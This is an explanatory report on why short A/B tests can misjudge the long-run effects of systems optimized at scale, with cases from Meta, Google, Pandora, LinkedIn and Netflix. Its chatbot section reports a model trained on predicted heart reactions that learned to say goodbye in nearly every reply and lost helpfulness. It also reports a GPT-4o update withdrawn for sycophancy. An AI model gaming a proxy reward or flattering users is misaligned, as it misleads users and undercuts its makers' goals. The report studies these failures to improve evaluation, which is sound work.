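# From Short User Experiments to Systems Optimized at Scale: What Can Be Predicted

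## What a short experiment measures and what happens at deployment

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users of a live product to one of two or more versions and compares what the groups do. Firms that run search engines, social networks and chatbots rely on these tests to decide which changes to release, and academic researchers run similar experiments on volunteers or paid participants. The results describe one version over a short time among the people who took part, whereas the released system will reach everyone and stay in use for years.

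Suppose a company gives its chatbot a warmer tone. For one week, a randomly chosen tenth of its users talk to the warmer version while another tenth keep the old one, and the users with the warmer version come back slightly more often. The company releases the new tone. A year later, all users have it, many have talked to the chatbot daily for months, and engineers have retuned it a dozen times, each time keeping whatever increased return visits. The result of the one-week experiment may or may not hold for this later chatbot.

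*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta social chatbot that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's engineers trained fifteen versions of it, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, and tested each of those eight for seven days, typically with 10 percent of traffic in each group. Seven of the eight did better than the version then in use. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth (roughly, the share of days on which a user engages) and 19.4 percent in depth (the amount of engagement among users who engage at all). Total engagement also rose over the period, though Nie and colleagues describe the rise as "not entirely attributable to model updates". Week-long comparisons between neighbouring versions are not a substitute for a year-long comparison between the last version and the first.

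*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, who said typical tests last between three days and three months. They agreed that platforms care most about outcomes over a quarter or a year, but that tests long enough to observe those outcomes are infeasible to run routinely. This report therefore distinguishes between short-run and long-run effects. The short-run effect is the difference between versions within a typical test, from one session to a few weeks. The long-run effect is the difference after months or years of continued exposure.

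### Random assignment and what it secures

Each user has two potential outcomes: the number of visits they would make with the warm tone and the number with the old one. The effect on that user is the difference, which nobody can observe because each user gets only one version. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over all users. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate this mean because it doesn't depend on users' habits. Apart from the version they get, the two groups differ only by chance, so the difference between their average numbers of visits estimates the average treatment effect.

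The protection covers comparisons between whole groups. Meta's depth measure leaves out users who never engaged during the week, and a new version can change which users are left out. If the new version attracts some extra people who chat only a little, depth falls even though nobody chats less.

The estimate also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, which randomization cannot guarantee. This is part of what statisticians call the "stable unit treatment value assumption", and an effect that violates it is called a spillover. If people with the warm chatbot show their conversations to friends in the comparison group, and the friends start chatting more, the gap between the groups shrinks even though the new tone increases use in both. Spillovers can also occur through software, where they are less visible. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under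 Data Sharing (2025)* analyses tests in which two recommendation algorithms learn from one shared pool of user data, so that each trains partly on behaviour the other has produced. This is one form of feedback loop, in which a system changes behaviour and then learns from the behaviour it changed.

### Four parts of the gap

Let Y(v, t, s, P) stand for the average outcome among people from population P who have used version v for time t, while a share s of everyone has the new system. The two quantities at issue are then:

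Test effect = Y(new, 1 week, 10%, test users) − Y(old, 1 week, 10%, test users)

Deployment effect = Y(retuned, 1 year, 100%, later users) − Y(old, 1 year, 0%, later users)

During the test, both groups are in the same environment, where some users are treated and others are not. The deployment effect compares what happens if the system is deployed with what happens if it is not, and only one of these will ever occur. Changing the four arguments one at a time, from their test values to their deployment values, splits the gap between the test effect and the deployment effect into four parts: time, share of users treated, further changes to the system, and differences in population. The following invented example measures return visits in arbitrary units.

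| Step | Contribution | Effect after this step |
|---|---|---|
| One-week test on a tenth of users | | +1.0 |
| A year of exposure instead of a week | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Everyone has the system | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Continued optimization for return visits | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Later users instead of test users | 0 | −0.3 |

The test's measurement was accurate, but the deployed system still does harm on this measure. Any of the four contributions can also be positive or zero. The time step here does not involve a sign reversal, in which the short-run and long-run effects point in opposite directions, because the original version is still worth +0.6 after a year. The total turns negative only when the retuning is included. This distinction matters for interpreting the industry evidence. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues report thought sign reversals were rare, but the paper covers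 the long-run effect of a single change, not the combined effect of many.

The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers and with the share treated held at a tenth, that the retuned chatbot would have scored +1.5 in a one-week test and 0 after a year. Moving first from a week to a year lowers the score by 0.4, and retuning then lowers it by 0.6, as in the table. If the retuning comes first, it raises the score by 0.5, and moving to a year then lowers it by 1.5. An analyst who blames time and one who blames optimization may therefore be describing the same facts, so anyone who reports how much each part contributed has to give the order.

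The share of users who get the new version has received the most mathematical attention. The full-rollout effect is the difference between a world in which everyone has the new version and one in which nobody does. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025), from the games platform Roblox, defines a test's bias as the effect measured when a share ρ is treated minus the full-rollout effect after the whole system has settled. When ρ is small, the old algorithm runs in nearly the same conditions as it would if everyone had it, while the new one has to work with content, training data and habits that the old one shaped. Any gain the new algorithm would get from a change in those conditions is an equilibrium effect, which appears only after users, producers or competitors have adjusted to a widely adopted system. Zheng and Zhao therefore expect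 small tests to favour the old version.

One way around the problem is to raise the share of people treated in stages and extrapolate. If the population's average outcome rises in a straight line with that share, the full-rollout effect is ten times the change between a share of zero and a share of 10 percent, but the random error is also ten times larger. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference (2024)* models the relationship as a polynomial of a given degree, which can be estimated from outcomes at several low shares. The estimate for full rollout then depends on the same polynomial holding at higher shares, which nobody has observed.

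Companies can also run a holdout, in which they keep a group of users on an old version, or without a feature, after moving everyone else. A year-long holdout measures the combined effect of time and accumulated retuning. It can miss part of the full-rollout effect, because the new system has already changed the people and content around the held-out users. It also doesn't separate the effect of one retuning from that of the next. Sigerson and colleagues write the outcome in such cases as a function of the whole sequence of treatments, Z₁ to Zₜ, and list recovering the effect of any single refinement as an open problem.

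External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, times, settings or versions other than those tested. Of these, experimenters most easily overlook differences in people. Microsoft's *External Validity of Online Experiments* points out that every company extrapolates to a population it has never experimented on, users in the future. A short test also overrepresents frequent users. Someone who opens the chatbot daily is certain to appear in a one-week test, while someone who opens it on one random day a month has about a 23 percent chance. If the warm tone pleases regulars and puts off occasional visitors, the test will overstate its appeal.

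### One version, or an objective

A short experiment tests a fixed treatment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* recommends holding the model version constant during a trial, since an update halfway through would make it unclear what caused the result, and advises reading a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. This is sound advice for learning what one version does. A deployed system, however, usually has an objective, a measured quantity that its makers train or select it to increase, such as return visits or thumbs-up ratings. They optimize the system by repeatedly changing it and keeping the changes that raise the objective. A company that approves an objective because of a good test result therefore also commits itself to later versions that nobody has yet built or tested.

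In an experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users leave on about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in live tests. The team then trained the chatbot on the predictions. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7 percent when training put a small weight on hearts, and by 28 percent when the weight was three times as large.

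The more heavily optimized chatbot also said goodbye more often, which nobody at Meta had asked for. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye in every reply, even when the user had typed gibberish. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, so farewells in the training data had received hearts at twice the average rate. The chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16 percent, compared with 4 percent with the smaller weight.

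Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. Hearts served as a surrogate, a short-run measure that stands in for a long-run outcome. But this correlation among users cannot establish that getting them to give more hearts would bring them back.

Each new version usually gets its own short test, which catches some failures. The scoring model trained on user traffic rated answers from the twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot above its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, an unusually high rate. In the live test, however, depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent, and the team set a ceiling on such scores for later versions. These weekly tests would all miss a loss that takes months to appear.

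*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, gives a model in which this can happen even to a company that only wants its users to be well off. A user looks at items one after another. The user's reflective side gets value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. The impulsive side takes the next item with probability p whether or not any interest remains. The expected session length is 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p), and the expected net value to the reflective side is (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

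With the invented values v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, sessions last 6 items on average and are worth 4 to the user. If the company makes its content more compulsive, raising p to 0.8, sessions lengthen to 9 items but their value drops to 1. At p = 0.85 the value would be negative, and the user would stay away. If the company instead makes its content hold interest longer, raising q to 0.875 with p still at 0.5, sessions also last 9 items but are worth 7. A test that records only session length cannot distinguish these two changes. The model is theoretical and does not establish how often real products lengthen sessions by becoming more compulsive.

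Retention seems a safer objective, since people can leave a product they regret using, but it is hard for firms to test. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research first compared chatbots on conversation length for about twelve hours. Only those that beat the previous best went on to a thirty-day retention test with at least 10,000 new users per group. This screening would have excluded a chatbot that had shorter conversations at first but retained more users after a month. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it also considers whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and concedes that an update had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew that update, made to GPT-4o in April 2025, because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users without good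 reason.

### Too low or too high?

People who work with short tests hold two opposite expectations about them, and both have decent reasons.

Those who think short tests understate effects argue first that effects build up over time. According to the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, a change to a social feed's ranking can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 15 percent of it has appeared by the end of a seven-day test. A YouTube experiment that made home-page recommendations more varied ran for over four months, and its effect on the number of daily viewers kept growing. Chatbot users may also have to unlearn old habits. *When Both Sides Adapt (2026)* notes that people avoid tasks at which earlier models failed, so they don't discover an improvement on those tasks until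 they try again.

When other people adjust, the effect can shift in the same direction. Zheng and Zhao report that a new thumbnail format on their platform had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive effect in analyses afterwards, in both phases of its release. They suggest that creators redesigned their images to suit the format and that the recommender then amplified what worked. They do not report the sizes of these effects or test either explanation.

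Short experiments may overstate the effect a change will have at deployment, partly because people try a new feature because it is new. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily active users by 7 percent soon after the experiment began, but by only 2.5 percent in the long run. People also learn to skip a prompt or discount flattery. In academic studies, participants who are paid to read a chatbot's message will probably read it, whereas people at home can close the window. *Long-term Measurements (2026)* adds that people engage differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations, and that long scheduled studies lose participants. Finally, companies release the changes with the best results, which are partly due to luck.

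Experimenters usually deal with novelty effects by discarding the first days of data, and one platform at the workshop does so as a rule. Other participants doubted that novelty often changes a decision. *When Both Sides Adapt* explains that discarding early data works less well for chatbots, because users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. Dropping the first days therefore also changes the mix of conversations being compared.

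Microsoft examined how much results change when a test runs for a second week. Among effects that were statistically significant after seven days, 9 percent had a fourteen-day estimate outside the original 95 percent confidence interval. For simple averages with a constant true effect, the figure should be about 0.6 percent. Looking only at significant results inflates this rate, though Microsoft found a similar pattern across all results. Some of the effects rose or fell steadily, as expected if users were learning or novelty was fading. Many others moved up and down from day to day with no trend, so correcting them upward or downward would not have helped.

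## Advertising on Google Search and Pandora: effects that grow for months

The effect of showing people more ads changes over time in a fairly predictable direction. A search engine that adds ads to its results page gets more clicks and more revenue the same day. Over the following weeks, users who keep seeing poor ads learn to skip them, a habit researchers call ad blindness. If the ads are good, users become more willing to look at them, which is called ad sightedness.

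Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site shows a group of users 1,000 ads a day and they click on 5 percent, for 50 clicks. The site then raises the number of ads to 1,200. At first users click on 4.6 percent, or about 55 ads. Three months later they click on 4.1 percent, or about 49, which is fewer than before the change. A one-week test would record most of the initial gain but little of the later decline.

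### How Google isolated what users learn

Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem. At Google, the learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate effect of a change in ads, and the immediate effect changes with the season and with other updates to the system. If the gap in clicks between two groups narrows from June to September, users may have learned to ignore the ads, or the September ads may be different. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it "basically impossible" to correct for such shifts with statistical models, so they changed the design of the experiment.

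Google randomly divides browsers into two groups using cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. Both groups see the usual ads for a while so that the researchers can check that the groups behave alike. One group then sees changed ads for about three months while the other keeps seeing the usual ones. Finally, both groups go back to the usual ads. Since they now see the same ads, any difference in their behaviour during this last period must come from what they experienced earlier. If the group that saw the changed ads clicks on 4.5 percent of ads and the other group on 5 percent, three months of the changed ads have made people 10 percent less likely to click.

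This comparison yields nothing until the treatment has ended. To follow the learning while it happens, Google added a comparison between long-treated and newly treated users. Each day, its system randomly draws some browsers from a large pool that almost always gets the usual ads, and shows them the changed ads for that day only. On day 60, the long-treated users have had two months of the changed ads, while that day's newcomers have had almost none. Both groups see the changed ads on the same day, so the season and other updates affect them alike. The learned effect on day t is the difference between their average click rates:

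L(t) = T_long(t) − T_new(t)

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted this difference for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case it moved towards a new stable level, and an exponential curve described the path reasonably well. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, give the general formula:

f(t) = γ + αe^(−βt)

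Here γ is the level at which learning stops and β is the speed of learning. Nobody has learned anything at the start, so f(0) = 0, which makes α equal to −γ and simplifies the formula to f(t) = γ(1 − e^(−βt)). Half of the learning happens in the first (ln 2)/β days. The long-run effect is γ plus the immediate effect, which researchers measure on the first day of exposure. Google's ten curves had the same β but different values of γ.

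That speed doesn't apply to every product. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) used the same design with logged-in members' accounts instead of cookies. About a million members saw each ad density throughout, and the researchers compared them with members of a pool of about 50 million who had a 0.42 percent chance of seeing it. A denser feed lowered click rates immediately and then further as members learned, but the learned drop was much smaller than the immediate one. Most of the learned effects were still changing after three months. They settled quickly for daily users but took much longer for people who had been away for a month.

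Three months is a long time to wait for a decision about ads, so Google's researchers also looked for short-run measures that would predict γ. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) traces both blindness and sightedness to the quality of the ads that people saw or clicked earlier. Quality here means how relevant the ad is and how good the page it links to is, and a short test can measure both. The resulting model is based on few observations because each required a separate long study. It predicts the effects of a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but the team found changes to the interface much harder to understand.

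Google acted on these findings twice. In 2011 it changed the auction that determines which ads appear and in what order, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business. A short test would probably have shown a loss of revenue, which would make this a sign reversal.

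### Twenty-one months of Pandora

Google's design measures how people respond to ads while they keep using the product, but on Pandora, an American internet radio service, the main question was whether listeners would keep listening. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and included more than 34 million listeners. Nine groups, each with 1 percent of Pandora's listeners, got three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A control group of another 10 percent got the standard four breaks an hour, with an average of 1.5 ads per break. The experiment assigned listeners to groups at random and assigned new listeners by the same rule.

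The schedules ranged from 3 to 12 ads an hour, but people heard between 2.7 and 5.0, partly because Pandora often had no suitable ad to play and varied the schedule only in its mobile apps. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of the ads people actually heard, using only the differences that random assignment had created between groups.

In the final month, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9 percent fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8 percent more. Over the whole range, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2.1 percent and the number of days people listened by 1.9 percent. How Pandora divided the ads among breaks made little difference. Only about 18 percent of the lost time came from people listening less on the days they used the service. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or quitting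 the service altogether.

These effects grew slowly. A 1 percent increase in ads reduced listening by roughly 0.02 percent at the start of the experiment and about 0.07 percent by the end. The gaps between groups widened for a year and mostly settled after 12 to 15 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues' summary of the experiment, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Goli and colleagues estimate that a test of a month or two could have understated the final effect by a factor of three. Part of the slow start may reflect Pandora's decision to phase in the new ad loads over six weeks. But listeners can also easily miss a few extra ads at first, and they may need months to change their habits after noticing them.

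A short test would have shown the direction of the effect but badly underestimated its size. A company needs to know the size to weigh lost listening against advertising revenue, but the researchers' agreement with Pandora prevented them from publishing that calculation.

More ads also led some listeners to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription, which cost $4.99 a month. About 1.1 percent of the listeners in the study had one before the experiment. Each additional ad per hour raised the share with a subscription at the end by 0.14 percentage points, and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (2025) describes a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users. The effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening again took more than a year. A six-month test could therefore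 have captured the full effect on subscriptions but not on listening.

### What Pandora's ordinary records would have suggested

Ad loads differed between listeners even without an experiment, because advertisers want some audiences more than others. Goli and colleagues used the 18 million people in the control group to test whether standard statistical methods could reproduce the experiment's result from these differences.

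| Method | Estimated change in listening hours per additional ad per hour |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | −2.1% |
| Comparing control listeners who heard different numbers of ads | −3.5% |
| The same comparison, adjusted for age, zip code and earlier listening | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertiser demand by age group and region | −11.5% |
| Comparing the same listeners before the experiment and in its final month | −6.6% |

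The last method covers only people who were already listening in May 2014, and the experimental estimate for them was −2.3 percent. All four methods without random assignment overstated the effect on hours, and adjusting for more characteristics made the error larger. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often a person may hear the same ad. Someone who listens all day uses up the available ads and then hears fewer per hour. Long listening therefore lowers the ad load, which makes ads appear in the records to reduce listening more than they do.

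The estimates implied that an additional ad per hour reduced the share of listeners who subscribed by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, when it actually raised that share. Without the experiment, Pandora's managers would have had little reason to doubt the estimates, which had a sensible explanation: people who dislike the free service might never value it enough to pay.

### Extrapolating from a week

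Some platforms have run enough long tests to guess how quickly an effect grows. Sigerson and colleagues report a half-life of about a month for ranking changes. With that half-life, an effect that starts at zero and follows the exponential curve reaches 1 − 2^(−t/30) of its final size after t days.

| Length of test | Share of final effect on the last day | Average share over the whole test |
|---|---|---|
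| 7 days | 15% | 8% |
| 14 days | 28% | 15% |
| 90 days | 88% | 58% |

The right-hand column matters because many experiments report an average over all days, including the early ones when the effect is still small. To estimate the final effect from the effect on day seven, a company would have to multiply by 6.7, which would increase the random error by the same factor. The multiplier depends heavily on the half-life. It would be 3.6 if the half-life were 15 days and 12.9 if it were 60.

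An analyst can't tell from the week's data which half-life is right. The curve is almost a straight line near its start, with slope βγ, so a large effect that develops slowly looks like a small one that develops fast. For example, a final effect of 1 with a half-life of 30 days and a final effect of 2 with a half-life of 62 days would both be at 0.15 on day seven. By day 90 they would have reached 0.88 and 1.27, and an analyst could tell them apart.

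Google could extrapolate because it kept one treatment fixed in each study, the response followed a smooth curve, and the studies ran long enough for the curve to begin flattening. Applying a half-life measured for one kind of change to another is risky. With a half-life of one month, an effect grows by only about a third between two months and a year. Pandora's effect could more than double over the same period, so an exponential curve for its ad loads would need a half-life of more than two months.

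Another difficulty is that LinkedIn's frequent and occasional users learned at different speeds. Suppose each group contributes half of a final effect, with a half-life of one week for frequent users and 90 days for occasional ones. A single exponential curve fitted to the combined effects at two and four weeks would level off at about 63 percent of the true final value. And if a company retunes its system every week, each release starts a new response before users have finished responding to the last one, so there is no single γ to estimate.

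### Problems that come with long experiments

A long experiment shows more of how the effect changes over time, but it also gives the groups more time to diverge for reasons unrelated to learning. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that such problems can affect the results more than the true difference between versions does.

Lost cookies are one source of error. Someone who clears their cookies looks like a new visitor and may be assigned to the other group, which dilutes the measured difference between the groups. People whose cookies survive for three months may also differ from everyone else. Critics often told Google's researchers that the learned effects might come from such differences. The researchers replied that ad quality predicted the effects, which would be surprising if cookie loss had caused them, and that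 stronger treatments had produced correspondingly larger effects. Pandora and LinkedIn largely avoided the problem by assigning user accounts, rather than cookies, to groups.

User accounts don't prevent uneven dropout. If extra ads drive away the people who dislike them most, the treated users who remain are unusually tolerant of ads. Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that puts ads between streams, starting from two weeks of click records for 41,768 users. Clicks rose in the first week, and the long-run effect among people who stayed was close to zero, but total future clicks fell because more of the treated users had left.

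Pandora's main estimate avoids this bias because it counts people who left as listening for zero hours. The breakdown into shorter listening and fewer days is less reliable because part of it covers only people who stayed. Goli and colleagues repeated the analysis using each listener's behaviour before the experiment and got similar results, but they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out the bias.

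Trends can also appear when nobody has changed. After two weeks, only frequent visitors have used a new feature on ten different days. If they liked it more from the beginning, a graph of the effect against days of use will rise even though each person's response is constant. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) raises this problem in work done at Microsoft. Google's method of detecting learning needs a large pool of users and substantial changes to the experimentation system, so the paper offers a less demanding alternative, which measures how much the treated group has changed since the start and subtracts the change in the control group.

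Researchers who only track a treatment's effect over time can mistake a seasonal change in that effect for learning. This could happen with Pandora's data, because the difference in ad load between its groups was larger in December, when advertisers buy more airtime, than in January. Google's comparison is less prone to this error because the long-treated and newly treated users see the same version on the same day.

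Researchers sometimes have to stop a test before its effect stabilizes. On the Microsoft News homepage, a test replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28 percent. The increase then shrank rapidly each day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people kept clicking because they expected the button to open Outlook.com, and Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them further.

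## Facebook's clickbait holdout and Netflix's 200 tests: how often short results hold

A month-long test of Pandora's ad loads would have shown the direction of the effect correctly but not its size. In a few known cases, a short test also got the direction wrong. Facebook gave a randomly chosen group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that push down material such as clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one month this group was more active on most measures, with about 0.4 percent more impressions (posts shown to users). After two years the group was less active than users with the normal feed. Switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads, had the largest effect.

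A reversal like this needs an immediate effect and a slower one in the opposite direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clickbait raises activity by 0.5 percent at once, while disappointment gradually lowers it by up to 1 percent, with a half-life of six months. After t months, the effect in percent is:

f(t) = 0.5 − (1 − 2^(−t/6))

This gives +0.45 after two weeks, +0.39 after one month and +0.29 after two months. The effect reaches zero at six months and is −0.44 after two years. A two-week test and a two-month test would both show a positive effect, although the long-run effect is negative. Facebook's actual result may also reflect other changes the company made to its ranking during those two years.

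YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it began to demote "trashy" videos and others that resembled tabloid stories. Cunningham and colleagues report that people were watching 0.5 percent less three weeks later, but more than a holdout group by three months. Facebook also tested a filter that let through only relevant notifications. Sigerson and colleagues report that people with the filter spent less time on Facebook at first but more than the control group after a year. Neither summary includes margins of error, and only the YouTube one includes a figure for the early loss.

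A better-documented case comes from Microsoft, which deliberately gave about half of 2.2 million users of its search engine, Bing, results from an older and worse ranking algorithm for 47 days in early 2011. Someone in this group who searched for "yahoo email" got Yahoo's general homepage first, followed by a how-to article. Song, Shi and Fu (2013) found in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* that people with the worse results made over 2 percent more distinct queries per session on the first day, because they had to rephrase their searches. The number of sessions per user also rose for three days and then fell. The decline became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. Over the whole experiment, the group with worse results used Bing on 0.3 percent fewer days.

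The early rise in sessions may have been chance. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) calculates that when a change has no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67 percent chance of falling outside the range that will hold 95 percent of estimates after three weeks. Experimenters who watch the estimate drift back towards zero often believe that users are changing their minds.

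The rise in queries was real, but more queries can mean that people are struggling. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave Bing users very poor results in another experiment. Queries per user went up by over 10 percent, and revenue per user by over 30 percent, since the ads had become relatively more useful than the search results. To avoid rewarding such failures, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

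queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A better search engine should raise the first two, while the third may fall because people find what they want sooner. Bing therefore relies heavily on sessions per user in its tests. But running a test longer barely reduces the margin of error on the percentage change, because the gap between frequent and occasional visitors widens over time, so Bing has to add more users instead.

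### The case that reversals are rare

Most participants in the 2026 workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe expected sign reversals mainly after changes to content quality or relevance, in games that get more money from players and then lose them, and in pricing tests where the time between booking and use distorts early results. They also thought published work overstates how often reversals happen, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper.

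At Microsoft, Kohavi and colleagues could not find one experiment in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction because users got used to a change or its novelty wore off. More often, significant effects grew in their original direction.

This standard misses some reversals. It excludes early effects that weren't statistically significant, and a test that ends after a few weeks can't show a change that takes months. Kohavi and colleagues also see little value in extending tests that are significantly negative after a couple of weeks, but YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos still looked harmful after three. A company that stops such tests early will rarely learn that one of them would have had a positive effect later.

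### What Netflix's 95 percent counts

The largest published comparison comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined tests of personalization algorithms that compared 1,098 new versions with a control. They used each version's first 14 days of data to predict its average effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. They judged a version worth launching if its effect was positive and statistically significant. Launch decisions based on the 14-day predictions matched those based on the 63-day measurements about 95 percent of the time.

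Agreement is easy when most versions have no detectable effect. Of the versions that the two-week data would have launched, 79 percent also passed at two months. But of all the versions that passed at two months, the two-week data would have picked out only 65 percent. Together, the three percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Launch at two months | No launch at two months |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on two weeks of data | 68 | 18 |
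| No launch on two weeks of data | 37 | 975 |

Never launching anything would have matched the two-month decision in 993 of the 1,098 cases, or 90 percent. The 95 percent figure also applies only to the choice of whether to launch. Zhang and colleagues report that about 79 percent of effects were not significant at two months, compared with about 86.5 percent of the two-week predictions, so the prediction and the two-month result must have differed in significance for at least 7.5 percent of versions.

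None of the versions that Netflix would have launched after two weeks had a significantly negative effect at two months. If there were about 86 such versions and their results were independent, a true rate of such reversals of up to 3.4 percent would still leave at least a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

The comparison is also easier to pass than it sounds, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days:

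63-day effect = (14/63) × effect in days 1–14 + (49/63) × effect in days 15–63

Suppose a version raises viewing by 1 percent for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2 percent for the next seven weeks. Its average effect over the 63 days is still about +0.07 percent, so a test of whether early results last would compare the first two weeks with the final week or two.

Short-term and long-term results can lead to the same decision even when the effects differ greatly in size. An effect that shrinks from 1 percent to 0.3 percent may justify a launch at either size, but the company would gain much less than it expected. Across Netflix's tests, the predictions were neither too high nor too low on average, but large misses were more common than in a normal distribution. The predictions are therefore more reliable for estimating the total gain from hundreds of tests than for deciding on a single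 costly change.

The 200 tests are also a selected sample, because a test had to run for at least 63 days to provide a two-month result. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually end ordinary tests early when the effects are very large, especially when a change is an obvious failure. They tend to reserve long holdouts for the most important changes. The effects in long tests may therefore be more moderate than in tests that teams stopped early. A 63-day test would also have been too short to reveal a reversal like the one in the invented clickbait example.

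Zhang and colleagues use the 65 percent figure to argue for shorter tests. Netflix would need about 53 percent more two-week tests to find as many good versions as the longer tests do, but the shorter cycle could increase its testing capacity by up to 300 percent. The argument is persuasive for improving a recommender over two months if extra tests require few resources, the additional ideas are as good as the earlier ones, and the gains add up. It doesn't account for any losses that appear after day 63.

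### Predicting the long run from short-run measures

Netflix's prediction is a simple form of the surrogate index, a method by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang that turns short-run measures into a prediction of a long-run outcome. Let S stand for the short-run measures, such as clicks and visits in the first week, and X for what the company knew about each user beforehand. W is the version the user got and Y is the long-run outcome, say visits over six months. From older records that contain both S and Y, the company estimates the average long-run outcome for each combination of short-run measures and user characteristics:

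h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

It then applies h to the users in a new one-week test. The predicted long-run effect is the average of h(S, X) in the group with the new version minus the average in the control group.

This prediction can be wrong even though the new test uses random assignment, because h comes from older records. It requires, among other things, that there be no unmeasured confounding between S and Y. For example, people with a lot of free time visit often this week and often next year. Suppose each additional visit in the first week is associated with ten more over six months, but eight of those ten reflect free time. A new ranking that causes 0.1 extra visits in the first week will then appear to add 1 visit over six months, when it actually adds 0.2. Many workshop participants doubted that a media platform could ever remove this kind of bias.

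The method also requires full mediation, which means the version affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run measures. In symbols, Y is independent of W given S and X. If two users have the same characteristics and behaved identically in the first week, knowing which of them had the new version must not help predict their later visits. Finally, the relationship h must also hold in the new experiment. A formula that worked for notifications may predict poorly for a ranking algorithm, and one from several years ago may no longer work even for notifications.

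When full mediation fails, the prediction can have the wrong sign, which is called the surrogate paradox. In a simple linear case, the long-run effect is βΔ + δ, where Δ is the effect on the short-run measure, β is the long-run change per unit of that measure, and δ is the long-run effect that doesn't pass through that measure. Suppose clickbait raises weekly activity by 0.4 percent and each percentage point of weekly activity adds half a point of yearly activity. The predicted yearly gain is 0.2 percent. If lost trust lowers yearly activity by 0.6 percent in ways the first week's data don't show, the net result is a 0.4 percent fall.

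The paradox can also arise from differences between users. Suppose half of users are frequent and half are occasional, and a new ranking leads frequent users to make 3 more visits each and occasional users to make 1 fewer. Average visits rise by 1. But if each early visit leads to 0.1 later visits for frequent users and 0.9 for occasional users, the average long-run effect is (0.3 − 0.9)/2 = −0.3 visits.

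The simplest surrogate is the short-run version of the long-run measure itself, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Sigerson and colleagues call it an autosurrogate and report that more elaborate formulas often fail to beat it. Netflix predicts each member's average daily activity over 63 days from the first 14 daily values:

predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Netflix estimated the coefficients either from the same members' behaviour before the test or from another test of a similar product change. The two approaches gave similar results. An autosurrogate is less useful for rare events such as holiday bookings, for radical product changes, or when raising revenue today reduces use later. Monthly active users also has no obvious short-run version that a one-week test could measure.

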